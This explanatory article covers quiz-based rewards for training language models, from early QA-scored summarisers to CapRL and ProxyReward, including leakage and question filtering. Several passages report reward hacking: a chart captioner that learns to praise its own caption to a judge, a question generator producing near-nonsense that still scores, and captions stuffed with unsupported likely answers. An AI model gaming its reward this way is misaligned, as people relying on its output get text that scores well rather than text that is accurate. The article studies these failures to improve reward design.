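# Quiz-based reward functions for training language models

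## What a quiz-based reward is

A quiz-based reward scores the text a language model writes during training. A second model uses the text to answer questions about a source it cannot see, such as a photograph or a report. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Researchers use the method for writing that has no single correct version, such as captions, summaries and long explanatory answers.

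*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to describe images and scored each description by how many multiple-choice questions about the image a text-only model could answer from it. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to long answers to open-ended questions. In its system, ProxyReward, a second model reads the answer and marks each statement in a list as true, false or not mentioned.

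### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that must learn to hold a room at 70°F. At first, the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. After each choice it receives a number called the reward, which is higher for turning the heater on in a cold room than for turning it off. After many trials, the thermostat settles on a sensible rule. Researchers call this rule the policy. It maps a situation to a choice or to probabilities over choices.

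In language-model training, the policy is the model. The situation is a prompt and the choice is a whole response, which usually gets a single reward for all its words. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and some procedure scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that responses like the higher-scoring ones become slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats. CapRL uses an algorithm called GRPO for the adjustment, and ProxyReward uses one called DPO.

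The policy gets one number per attempt, with no description of what a better response would have contained. The scoring therefore has to be practical to repeat many thousands of times, which mostly rules out human readers, and any quality that the score doesn't measure can change unchecked during training.

Some tasks are easy to score with a program. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program can extract the last number in the response and check that it is 77. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are small checks that a function returns the right output for known inputs. A score that comes from comparison with a fixed correct result is called a verifiable reward. Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer and requires the scorer to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

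Captions, summaries and reports, like the opportunity-cost request, can be written well in many ways. Two people can both describe a photograph well while choosing different details, words and order. The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is to train the model to imitate one reference caption per image, but Xing and colleagues object that this ties the model to one of many good descriptions. Long answers are harder still, because nobody has written a reference answer for most open-ended questions. A quiz tests what a reader can learn from the text without requiring particular wording.

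### From source to score

The process starts with a source, which can be a document, an image, a recording, or a reference text that stands in for one of these. A question writer, usually another model, turns the source into a quiz, which is a set of questions with an answer key. In CapRL and ProxyReward, this happens before training. During training, the policy receives its prompt but not the quiz, and writes an output. A model called the reader then answers the questions, given the output but not the source. A program compares the reader's answers with the key.

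Withholding the source from the reader makes the score depend on the output. A reader that could look at the photograph would do as well with a useless caption as with a good one. For the same reason, the reader needs a way to decline, so CapRL's prompt offers the option "Can not answer based on the caption" and includes an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. Despite the instruction, a reader can still pick the right option from prior knowledge or from a clue in the question. Researchers call this leakage and try to filter out questions that allow it.

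The basic score is

R(y) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[A(y, qₖ) = aₖ]

Here y is the policy's output, K is the number of questions in the quiz, qₖ is the k-th question, and aₖ is its answer in the key. A(y, qₖ) is the reader's answer to qₖ when given only y. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Σₖ adds these values over all K questions, and dividing by K turns the total into a share between 0 and 1.

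*Closing the Verification Loop* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula almost unchanged to train a model that describes sound recordings. Its question writer works from a reference caption and gives each question four plausible wrong options and a "not given" option.

### Two summaries of one paragraph

Take an invented paragraph from a local newspaper:

> The Harrow Street library closed on 3 March after a burst pipe flooded its basement. Staff moved 4,000 books to the town hall, where people can borrow them on weekdays. The council expects repairs to cost £120,000 and plans to reopen the building in September. The children's room, on the upper floor, escaped damage.

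Suppose the policy writes two summaries of it. One is terse:

> Harrow Street library shut 3 March, burst pipe. Basement and children's room flooded. 4,000 books moved to town hall. Repairs £120,000. Reopens September.

The other is fluent:

A burst pipe has closed the Harrow Street library. Staff have moved 4,000 books to the town hall, where people can borrow them on weekdays. The council plans to reopen the library later in the year.

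With a quiz of four questions, a competent reader would answer like this:

| Question | Answer key | Reader's answer from the terse summary | Reader's answer from the fluent summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the library to close? | A burst pipe | A burst pipe | A burst pipe |
| Where did staff move the books? | The town hall | The town hall | The town hall |
| How much does the council expect repairs to cost? | £120,000 | £120,000 | Not given |
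| In which month does the council plan to reopen the building? | September | September | Not given |
| **Score** | | **4/4 = 1.0** | **2/4 = 0.5** |

Training on these scores would make text like the terse summary more probable. That may suit a reader who wants the facts, since the fluent summary omits the cost and the date. But according to the terse summary, the flood reached the children's room, which contradicts the newspaper paragraph. This error doesn't lower the summary's score because no quiz question covers that room.

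The formula also gives omissions and errors the same score on the points it tests. If the fluent summary had given October as the reopening date, the reader would have answered "October" and scored zero, the same as for "not given".

### The same summaries under other rewards

In a quiz-based reward, the policy writes the text, another model answers the questions, and the policy is rewarded for right answers. An ordinary verifiable reward checks an answer that the policy itself gives, but neither summary ends in a result like 77 that could be checked. A trainer could instead show the policy the newspaper paragraph, ask when the library reopens and reward "September". That would train reading, and a model could get every such question right while still writing either summary.

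A rubric is a list of criteria that a grading model checks directly against an output. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that criteria should be explicit, organised, separate from one another and independently checkable. A rubric for the library summaries might require that the text name the cause of the closure, say where the books are, contradict nothing in the source and use complete sentences. The fluent summary meets all four criteria, while the terse one meets two. If the last two criteria were replaced with "states the repair cost" and "states the reopening month", the terse summary would rank higher.

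A rubric with criteria like those is very close to a quiz. The criterion "States that repairs will cost £120,000" tests the same fact as the third question in the table, but the grader is given the figure and looks for it, while the quiz reader is given only the question and must find the figure in the summary. A rubric can also cover things that comprehension questions can't test, such as tone or sentence structure. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a drawback of rubrics, which is that they depend strongly on the quality of the grading model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure: a grader may accept responses that stronger judges reject on the same criterion, or the rubric itself may have design limits. A quiz can fail in both ways too, because the reader may misread the summary or the quiz may be missing a question.

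A holistic judge reads the output and returns one overall score or preference. One of the judges that Xing and colleagues compared with their quiz gave each caption a single number from 1 to 5 for coverage, detail and accuracy together. The judge prompt in ProxyReward is closer to a rubric, since it asks for ratings of accuracy, coherence, factuality and comprehensiveness from 1 to 10. A judge that has the newspaper paragraph might give the terse summary a 2 for the flooded children's room, or a 4 for fitting so much into five short lines. The fluent summary could score anywhere in the same range. A reader could not tell from the number alone which consideration decided it. Still, unlike the quiz in the table, a judge can react to the false claim even if nobody wrote a question about it.

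Persuasive text can also raise a judge's score. In *LineupRL*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe line charts, using a judge's grade as one of the rewards. In the example they print, much of the trained model's caption is about the caption itself, with claims that it "captures every detail of the chart" and that anyone could redraw the chart from it.

This is reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". The paper distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from loopholes in the environment where the model trains, but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term more broadly to include neglect of qualities that nobody measures. By this broader definition, a policy would be hacking the quiz if its notes drifted toward the terse library summary and handled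 facts the quiz doesn't test less and less carefully, even though it had found no trick.

### What "verifiable" covers

Xing and colleagues present CapRL as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The label fits the last step of the process, in which a program checks the reader's multiple-choice answer against the answer key. A verifiable reward doesn't require a unique correct output. Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term, recalls that it was originally going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards". He points out that a unit test can verify code even when many different programs would be correct. Similarly, many different captions can pass the same quiz.

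In the primes example, the program checks exactly what the user asked for, but in a quiz it checks a second model's answers to questions that a third model usually wrote. Either model can be wrong. A clear summary loses a mark if the second model misreads it, and an error in the answer key can penalise outputs that state the truth.

How reliable the answer key is depends on its source. In ProxyReward, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the statements and answers from the user's question alone, with no source document. "True" in that key means only that GPT-4o-mini produced the statement as true, and Guo and colleagues list biases and errors in these generated answers among their limitations. Ma and colleagues take their key from a reference caption, so the reference itself scores about 1. Their reward measures how much of the reference a new caption preserves, including any mistakes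 about the recording.

No program checks whether a high score means good writing. Both running systems are built on the assumption that it does. Xing and colleagues propose that a caption's quality is "proportional to its utility", meaning its usefulness for answering questions. Guo and colleagues "hypothesize" that the best long answer is one that lets a model get every question right. A low score is reasonable evidence of bad writing, since a summary that leaves its reader unable to answer basic questions has probably failed. A high score is weaker evidence of good writing, as the terse library summary shows with its perfect score.

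The line-chart experiment gives some idea of how badly a quiz-based reward can fail even when every answer is compared with the key mechanically. Zhang and colleagues also trained their model with a quiz in the style of CapRL. Only 28% of the questions that a vision model wrote about the charts passed a check against the underlying numbers with their original answers intact, and most of those asked only in which interval the line reached its highest or lowest point. The captions came to reflect this focus on position, and one example mentions 21 positions in time but no values. On one benchmark, other models given a caption picked the right series out of four candidates 55% of the time before this training and 45% after it. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival reward. They also argue that models find it far harder to pose and answer questions about a time series than about a natural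 image, so the result is weak evidence about the photographs in CapRL's training set, though that set also contains charts and documents.

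## Early quiz scores for summaries, captions and reports

Researchers were training models on quiz scores by 2018. Over the next six years they tried the method on news summaries and image captions, and they used similar quizzes to evaluate articles and long reports. The models of that period were far weaker than today's, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of what a current system would achieve. But current designs resemble the early ones and share some of their problems.

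The usual score for a summary at the time was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases the summary shares with one written by a person. A good summary that uses different words gets a low score. Questions offered a way to check the content instead.

### Blanks in human summaries

Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, trained a model to summarise CNN articles by selecting words from them. Each article came with a human summary of three or four sentences, which a program turned into a quiz by blanking out one word in each sentence. For example, it could remove "Liberia" from "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday" and make that the answer. One version of the system removed a name wherever the sentence had one, and the other removed the grammatical root of the sentence, usually the main verb.

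The reader was a small neural network that took in the question and the selected words and gave a probability to each possible answer. The quiz part of the reward was

Q(y) = (1/K) Σₖ log P(aₖ | y, qₖ)

Here P(aₖ | y, qₖ) is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer. The basic score described earlier awards 1 or 0 for each question, whereas this one gives partial credit. If a better summary raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 10%, the reward goes up even if the reader's top choice is still wrong.

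The quiz was only one of four parts of the reward:

R(y) = Q(y) + γB(y) − αS(y) − βL(y)

B(y) is the share of word pairs in the human summary that also appear in the model's summary. S(y) counts the switches between selecting and skipping words, so subtracting it favours unbroken phrases. L(y) is the distance from a target length, and γ, α and β are coefficients. During training, the model sampled summaries of an article, and the algorithm adjusted the model's weights in proportion to each summary's reward. The model needed the questions and the reader only during training.

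The summaries scored 11.6 on ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts shared word pairs, against 10.9 for the best earlier system in the comparison. This gain is hard to attribute to the questions, because B(y) rewards shared word pairs directly. Using five questions per article instead of one made almost no difference. With five questions about names, the reader also answered only 15% correctly on articles outside its training set.

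In a follow-up, *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, Arumae and Liu (2019) used the first 400 words of each article instead of the first 100, and up to ten questions. They also tested for leakage by giving the reader the questions without any text. When the missing word was a main verb, the reader got 35% of the questions right without text and 36% with the full article, so the article barely helped. When the missing word was a name, the reader got 16% right without text and 54% with an ideal selection of words from the article. Arumae and Liu had favoured main verbs in 2018, but after this test they recommended names.

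In the follow-up, crowd workers who saw the quiz-trained model's selections in bold within the article filled in 62% of the blanks correctly, compared with 52% for summaries from an earlier system and 87% for human summaries. But when the same workers rated how informative the summaries were, the quiz-trained model and the earlier system both averaged 2.14 out of 5. A version of the model without reinforcement learning reached 54% on the blanks, but it also lacked the other parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

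In *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) used the same kind of question in a metric called APES. On 204 news documents, APES correlated with human scores for content at 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the best version of ROUGE. They also built a summariser to raise APES scores, directing its attention to important names instead of using reinforcement learning. In their main example, the score rose from 0.33 to 1.00 because the new summary added that a football club had fined two players. But the new summary also contains the clause "heskey joined on short-term deals in december, and have helped", which is worse English than the version it replaced.

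*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric...* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) used a stronger, pretrained reader, and its metric did as well as APES or better. In one comparison, APES's average score for each system correlated with human judgments at 0.58 to 0.73, depending on the coefficient, but its scores for individual summaries correlated at 0.10 or less. The lower figure is more relevant for training because a reward has to score individual texts, although some of the noise will average out over many updates.

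### Questions from the article itself

All of these quizzes required a human summary. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement by making the questions from the article. They also replaced the reader with BERT, a pretrained language model, further trained on questions that people had written about Wikipedia passages. They computed two scores, one for how many words the reader's answer shares with the correct answer and one for the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer.

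Scialom and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of summaries of 100 news articles. The probability score had a correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, which is how well a summary captured the important parts. The word-overlap score had correlations of 0.08 and 0.20, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words in common, had 0.13 and 0.18. These correlations are all weak, but the probability score was clearly the best. Oddly, it did better with questions from the article than with questions from the human summary, even though the person who wrote the summary had already picked out what matters.

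For training, Scialom and colleagues combined both question scores with ROUGE-L. They fitted the weights to human ratings, which gave 2.27 for the probability score, 0.64 for the overlap score and 0.86 for ROUGE-L. So the full reward still used a human summary, even though the question scores didn't. The training loss was

L = γL_RL + (1 − γ)L_ML

L_ML is the ordinary loss for imitating the human summary word by word. L_RL makes a sampled summary more likely if its reward is higher than that of the model's default summary, and less likely if its reward is lower. With γ = 0.5, the two losses had equal weight.

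Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.4 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | 41.6 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Question scores and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 38.3 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Question scores and ROUGE-L, fitted weights | 37.9 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus test articles without summaries | 38.0 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
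| Human summaries | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-L score wrote the least readable summaries by a wide margin, and they often began sensibly and then drifted into nonsense. The reward that included question scores raised relevance without causing this problem, but none of the versions produced more readable summaries than imitation did.

The training mixture may explain part of the contrast. Earlier work with a ROUGE reward had set γ to 0.9984, which leaves almost no weight on imitation. Scialom and colleagues specify the even split only for the rewards that include questions. If their ROUGE run kept the older setting, it had much less imitation training to keep its language from drifting.

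Because question scores don't require a reference summary, the last model in the table could also be trained on articles without one. These articles made up half of its training data, and the question scores were the only reward for them. They came from the test set, so the model had trained on the texts that the raters later used, though not on their human summaries. When the articles came from a separate validation set instead, relevance was nearly the same, at 6.75, but readability fell to 6.40.

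### A warning from question generation

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, found that a question-answering system could be a bad source of reward. Their model had to write a question that fitted a given passage and answer. One reward was the question-answering system's accuracy on the new question, and another was the probability a language model assigned to the question. Earlier researchers had used both rewards without asking people to judge the results.

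Training raised the scores, but people rated the questions lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, training on the two rewards together lowered the fluency rating from 3.34 to 3.05 and the relevance rating from 3.12 to 2.75. In one example, the model was supposed to ask about John and Charles Wesley, whose names were followed by "(anglicans)" in the passage. After training on the question-answering reward alone, it wrote "who in anglicans ?" This is hardly a question, but it points to the right place in the passage, so the question-answering system could still find the answer.

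The scores still correlated with human ratings, at 0.44 for relevance and 0.36 for fluency, and they were good at identifying the worst questions. They were much worse at separating decent questions from excellent ones, and training pushes a model into that upper range. Hosking and Riedel suggested using the scores to rank or filter finished questions, so that the model could not learn the scores' weaknesses.

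Scialom and Staiano (2019) repeated the warning in *Ask to Learn* and proposed a reward with two opposing parts. Their model had to write questions that a reader could answer from the rest of a paragraph but not from the sentence the model was given. A question that makes every answer easy to find scores higher on the first part but lower on the second.

Some rewards of this kind backfired, but in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020), training on a relevance reward alone substantially improved human ratings of fluency, relevance and answerability, apparently because it reduced one common type of error. The outcome seems to depend on whether the reward targets a fault the model actually has, which only human ratings can show.

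### Captions that answer people's questions

A program that blanks out names produces questions without regard to what anyone wants to know. *CAPWAP* (Fisch, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore used questions from four existing collections about images. One came from VizWiz, an app through which visually impaired people send in photographs and ask about them. "There is a green bus" may be an accurate caption, but it is useless to someone who wants to know where the bus is going. The captioning model never saw the question for a new image, so it had to learn from past questions what people tend to ask. Only the VizWiz questions came from people who needed the answers. Those in the other three collections were written by crowd workers or generated from templates.

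The reader was a larger version of BERT that could also return "no answer", and the reward measured the overlap between its answer and the correct one. Fisch and colleagues updated the model using the difference between the reward for a sampled caption and the reward for the model's most likely caption. This led to a sparse-reward problem at the start of training. Hardly any captions answered the questions, so both rewards were usually zero, and with no difference between them the model learned nothing.

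They addressed this by first showing the model some successful captions. They trained a helper model to take an image, a question and its answer, and write a caption containing that answer. To train the helper without existing examples of this task, they took ordinary captions, used another model to generate a question and answer from each, and had the helper reconstruct the caption. They then ran the helper on the real questions, kept the captions that led the reader to the right answer, and trained the captioning model to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

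Reinforcement learning helped on all four collections even without this extra stage. On VizWiz, the reader's score rose from 12.6 with ordinary captions to 28.5. The extra stage then raised the score slightly on two collections and lowered it on the other two, including VizWiz. Its clearer benefit was fluency, which raters judged higher on three collections and almost the same on VizWiz, where the helper's captions were noisier.

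Raters also compared the final captions with ordinary ones. On VizWiz, they found the final caption more informative in 37% of cases and less informative in 20%, a much smaller advantage than the reader's scores suggest. On every dataset, they judged the final captions less fluent in more than 60% of cases. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not enforce fluency or penalise irrelevant or untrue statements.

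They also tried rewarding any caption that contained the answer word for word, without using a reader. On VizWiz, 39% of captions then contained the answer, up from 34%, but the reader could recover it exactly in only 13.5% of cases, down from 22%. The model had learned to include likely answers without anything to support them.

### Exams for articles and reports

For longer texts, researchers first used quizzes only for evaluation. *EXAM* (Sander and Dietz, 2021) scored articles that 16 search systems had assembled from Wikipedia paragraphs for topics such as Darwin's theory of evolution. The topics came from school textbook chapters, which supplied 2,320 ready-made multiple-choice questions on 131 topics.

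The resulting ranking of the systems had a correlation of about 0.74 with the official ranking, which relied on human assessments of relevance. ROUGE, with the textbook chapters as references, had a correlation of about zero, probably because textbooks and Wikipedia use different wording. EXAM's success is surprising because the reader answered the questions so poorly. The best systems scored only 0.17, and so did the textbook chapters. Averaging over so many questions evidently made the scores reliable enough to rank whole systems, but a score for a single article would be much less reliable. Sander and Dietz suggested that EXAM could serve as a training signal, but didn't test this. They also noted that it measures only how much relevant content is present, so an evaluator has to limit length separately.

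*Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems* (Farzi and Dietz, 2024) replaced EXAM's weak reader with a language model, which allowed open-ended questions. GPT-3.5 drafted the questions, and people could revise them. The new reader graded, on a scale from 0 to 5, how well a passage answered each question, so the method is partly a quiz and partly a rubric.

*PROXYQA* (Tan and Guo, 2024) introduced a test for long reports based on 100 broad questions. One is about the history of two techniques for spreading the training of a large model over many chips. Five experienced researchers wrote the questions, decided what a good report on each would have to include, and turned those points into short true-or-false items, about 15.5 per question. They added to one another's lists until everyone agreed that the coverage was sufficient. The models under test don't see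 the items.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo served as readers, answering "True", "False" or "Not mentioned" for each item using only the report. Tan and Guo averaged the two readers' accuracy. Without the "Not mentioned" option, a reader could get about half the items right by guessing. Even the best system, Microsoft's New Bing, scored only 39%. Long reports could still score poorly, as one early open model averaged about 1,900 words per report and scored 4%.

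People checked 100 of GPT-4's answers and found that 91% followed properly from the report. Tan and Guo also had five postgraduate students compare reports by New Bing and GPT-4 Turbo. The quiz matched the students' choices 63% to 66% of the time, depending on the counting method, while the students agreed with each other only 52% of the time. GPT-4 judges that rated whole reports matched individual students' choices about 45% of the time. These percentages come from just 20 reports and a single pair of systems. The quiz gave the same result in 88% of repeated runs, though this consistency doesn't show that its results are right.

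Tan and Guo state that their quiz items cannot measure hallucination, meaning invented content in a report. ProxyReward later used their quiz format for training, but without the human experts.

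## Writing and filtering the questions

PROXYQA uses quizzes that experts wrote by hand for 100 questions. A training run needs quizzes for thousands of sources, so a model usually drafts them. Someone still has to choose the sources and the facts worth asking about, remove the bad questions, and decide how many to use per source.

### Choosing sources and facts

For CapRL, Xing and colleagues collected photographs, charts and documents from the web and public datasets. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision model with 72 billion weights, then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each image. The model was prompted to write challenging questions about the image content and given two examples, one about the colour of a kayak and one about the best method in a table of results. The prompt has little guidance on which facts to pick, so what a caption has to cover depends mostly on which facts the model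 tends to write questions about.

A more specific prompt can greatly narrow the range of questions in a quiz. In the line-chart experiment, Zhang and colleagues adapted CapRL's prompt to charts without labels on individual points. Nobody could read exact values off such a chart, so they told the question writer to ask about the line's shape and the position of its features. Of the questions that passed their checks, 99.4% offered four time intervals as the options. The caption that mentioned 21 positions and no values suited that quiz well.

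The wording matters too, because the reader sees only the policy's text. A question about what "the second paragraph" describes is useless for testing even a good summary. *SPARK* (2026), which generates questions from scientific papers, discards any question that matches one of 21 text patterns, including "the authors", "the passage" and "according to the provided". This filter takes almost no compute, but it misses questions that depend on the original document without using a listed phrase.

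### Multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer questions

The reopening date in the library paragraph could become any of these:

| Format | Example | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | When does the council plan to reopen the library? January, April, June, September, or not given | A program compares one letter with the key |
| True-or-false | The council plans to reopen the library in September. True, false, or not mentioned | A program compares one label with the key |
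| Short-answer | When does the council plan to reopen the library? | A program measures word overlap, or another model judges the answer |

Short-answer questions give the reader the fewest clues. Suppose a summary says only that the library will reopen in autumn. If the question is multiple-choice, the reader can infer that the answer is September, the only autumn month listed. If it is short-answer, the reader would have to reply "autumn", and the grader would have to decide whether that counts. A word-overlap program would give it no credit. A grading model could grade the answer better, but it adds a model call for every answer and can make mistakes.

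Multiple-choice grading avoids this problem, which is why CapRL uses the format, but it needs plausible wrong options. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions from case reports, includes their plausibility in its quality score. Zhang and colleagues' reward amounts to a single multiple-choice question, in which a model reads a caption and picks the matching series of numbers from four candidates. They found that when the wrong candidates were made by shuffling or reversing the true series, the model picked the right one 72.5% of the time without reading any caption, compared with 25% by chance.

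They therefore took the wrong candidates from other real series. Choosing them at random made the task too easy, since a caption could succeed by giving only the rough level of the line. When the candidates had nearly the same average, spread and range as the true series, a caption had to describe the finer shape of that series. Captions from the model trained with these closer candidates implied 51% of the reference captions, compared with 35% for the model trained with random ones, even though the second model earned higher rewards in training.

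True-or-false statements suit facts that have no natural set of alternatives, such as the reason for a decision. But the statement contains the whole fact, so the reader only has to confirm it. A good set also needs false statements. "The flood damaged the children's room", for which the correct answer is "false", would have caught the error in the terse library summary, because a reader of that summary would answer "true". Guessing can raise scores in both true-or-false and multiple-choice formats unless the reader can decline to answer.

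### CapRL's filter

A model's draft questions include some with wrong answers and some that anyone could guess. Xing and colleagues remove both with one test. A much smaller vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers each question with the image and again without it. The question stays only if the model is right with the image and wrong without it:

Q = {(q, a) ∈ D : M(q, I) = a and M(q) ≠ a}

D is the set of draft questions q, each paired with its answer a, and I is the image. M(q, I) is the small model's answer when given the image, and M(q) is its answer without it. Q is the set of questions that remain.

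A single answer depends partly on luck, so the model tries each question four times in each condition, with the options in a new order each time. The filter then keeps questions with high accuracy with the image and low accuracy without it. Suppose that "high" means at least three right answers out of four and "low" means at most one. For an invented photograph of a person in a red kayak, the results might look like this:

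| Question | Answer key | Right with the image | Right without the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the kayak? | Red | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Keep |
| What is the person in the kayak holding: a paddle, a guitar, a tennis racket or an umbrella? | A paddle | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Discard |
| How many ducks are on the water? | Five | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Discard |

The paddle question leaks its answer because it mentions the kayak, which makes a paddle the obvious guess even without the photograph. The duck question fails because either the answer key is wrong or the small model can't count the ducks, and the filter treats both cases alike.

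Repeated attempts make the filter more reliable. If the model can guess the answer to a question without the image 60% of the time, the question has a 40% chance of passing the filter with one attempt, but only an 18% chance with four attempts and the cut-off above.

One of the two examples in the question writer's prompt would probably fail this test. It asks which method is the most accurate. The options are "a", "b", "c" and "Ours", and the correct answer is "Ours". Researchers rarely publish tables in which their own method isn't the best, so a model could guess the answer without seeing the table.

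About 75,000 images remained after filtering. To see what the filter contributed, Xing and colleagues trained one model on 20,000 examples that had passed and another on 20,000 that had leaked. A text-only model then answered benchmark questions about images using each model's captions. It scored 1.1 points lower on average over five benchmarks with captions from the model trained on leaky examples. The loss is modest, and Xing and colleagues point out that their strict filter also discards questions with only slight leakage. A question that the reader always gets right adds the same amount to every caption's score, so it wastes a place in the quiz but doesn't favour a bad caption.

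The check with the image leaves a wrong answer in the key if the 72B model and the 3B model misread a chart in the same way. Zhang and colleagues had the numbers behind their charts, so they could check 95,329 model-written questions more reliably, using code. Of these questions, 21.5% were usable but had a wrong answer in the key, and another 50.6% were ambiguous, impossible to settle from the data or otherwise faulty. CapRL's draft questions were probably better, because charts of this kind are unusually hard for vision models. But questions about ordinary photographs can't be checked this way, because the photographs come with no table of numbers.

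CapRL's policy starts out as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the same model used to filter the questions, so nearly every question in the final set concerns something the untrained policy could already identify when asked. Training on these questions can teach the policy to mention such details without a prompt, but it offers little reward for identifying details that were previously too hard.

### Leakage and the choice of reader

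Whether a question leaks depends on the model that answers it. A much larger model may know the height of a particular tower when a 3B model doesn't. CapRL's reader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, is a text-only model of the same family and size as the filter model, so the two probably make similar guesses. If a trainer switched to a larger reader, questions that passed the filter could leak.

It is safer to run the test without the source on the reader that will do the scoring, using the scoring prompt and an empty caption. When the source is an image, a text-only reader can't take the test with the source, so a vision model, preferably a strong one, has to check the answers. When the source is a text, one model can do both. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CapRL, also trained image generators, using the written prompt as the source. For that task, a single text model filtered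 the questions by answering them with and without the prompt.

Well-known texts are harder to deal with because the reader may have seen a famous novel or a Wikipedia article many times in training. A filter that removes every question the reader can answer from its training will remove the central facts before the obscure details. Fewer of the remaining questions can be answered without the summary, but the quiz then rewards summaries for including trivia.

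Some leakage appears only once the reader has the output. "Whom does the heroine marry?" can't be answered on its own, so it passes the filter, but most models could answer it from a summary that only identifies the book as *Pride and Prejudice*. CapRL's reader prompt tries to prevent this with an example in which a caption mentions a British flag and the question asks for the flag's colours. The correct response in the example is that the caption doesn't give them. A trainer could also test whether the questions can be answered from the source's title alone. Using recent or private documents avoids most of the problem.

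A trainer can also keep the leaky questions and correct the score. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained a model to keep a running summary of a long document or conversation. Part of their reward measures how much the summary helps a second model predict a target, such as the answers to later questions:

S(y) = log P(a | y) − log P(a)

P(a | y) is the probability the second model gives to the target a when it has the summary y, and P(a) is the probability it gives without the summary. Suppose the summary raises the probability of one answer from 60% to 66% and of another from 5% to 45%. If the score were log P(a | y) alone, the first answer would score higher, at −0.42 against −0.80. Subtracting log P(a) gives the first 0.10 and the second 2.20, which reflects how much the summary helped.

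This correction is useful for comparing scores across sources. It helps less when comparing captions of the same image on the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves their order unchanged. Removing the leaky questions would make room for questions that distinguish between the captions.

### How many questions per source

CapRL uses however many of the original five questions per image pass filtering. To test how much the number matters, Xing and colleagues took 20,000 images that had kept three questions each and trained separate models with one, two or all three. The captions averaged 48.0, 48.5 and 48.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 40.6 for the untrained model. One question per image produced almost all of the gain, and the remaining half a point is small enough that another training run might not reproduce it.

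One question is weak evidence of a caption's quality. Suppose caption A would let the reader answer 70% of the questions someone might ask about an image, and caption B would let them answer 60%. If their successes are independent, A will score higher on a random question 28% of the time, B will score higher 18% of the time, and they will tie the other 54%.

Over 20,000 such comparisons, however, A would win about 5,600 and B about 3,600, a difference far too large to be chance. Training benefits from this because the same weights produce the captions for every image, so an update based on one chart can strengthen a general habit, such as reading out the figures, that helps with the next. About three-quarters of the gain from one question per image came from the two chart and infographic benchmarks, where this habit would be especially useful. The policy also isn't given the question, so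 it can't limit its caption to the one fact the quiz will test.

More images reduce random error, but they don't correct a consistent bias in the questions. If the question writer often asks about colour and rarely about position, the same imbalance will persist across 20,000 images, and facts that no question covers will remain untested.

A similar test on 10,000 videos in CapRL++ gave average scores of 45.2, 46.5 and 46.5 for one, four and eight questions per video, compared with 39.7 without training. The extra questions helped most on a benchmark about when events happen, where the score rose from 17.0 with one question to 19.4 with four. The quizzes mixed questions about timing with more general ones, so a video with one question often had none about timing. A few questions per source may be enough for common kinds of fact, while rarer kinds need more questions or a quota.

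### ProxyReward's questions from memory

ProxyReward's question writer had no source material, unlike CapRL's, which had access to the image. Guo and colleagues chose 40 subject areas by hand, including computer science, history and policy, and had GPT-4o-mini write 9,271 prompts that call for long answers. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini then identified the key content of a good answer and turned it into true-or-false items. This produced 156,506 items, or about 17 per prompt.

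The answer is "true" for all five sample items in the instructions and for most items in the finished set. Guo and colleagues preferred true items because they considered false statements insufficiently relevant to the prompt. This argument is doubtful, since the false statement about the children's room is highly relevant to the library story. A long answer can still lose a mark by contradicting a true item, but with few false items, the quiz rarely tests whether the answer repeats a common misconception.

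The method is cheap and works for any topic, but the answer key relies entirely on what GPT-4o-mini learned in training. If GPT-4o-mini gets a date wrong, training pushes the policy towards the error. The key can't cover events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ends, and it is more likely to contain mistakes on obscure subjects. A filter like CapRL's can't catch these errors, because the model that checks the answers has no source to work from.

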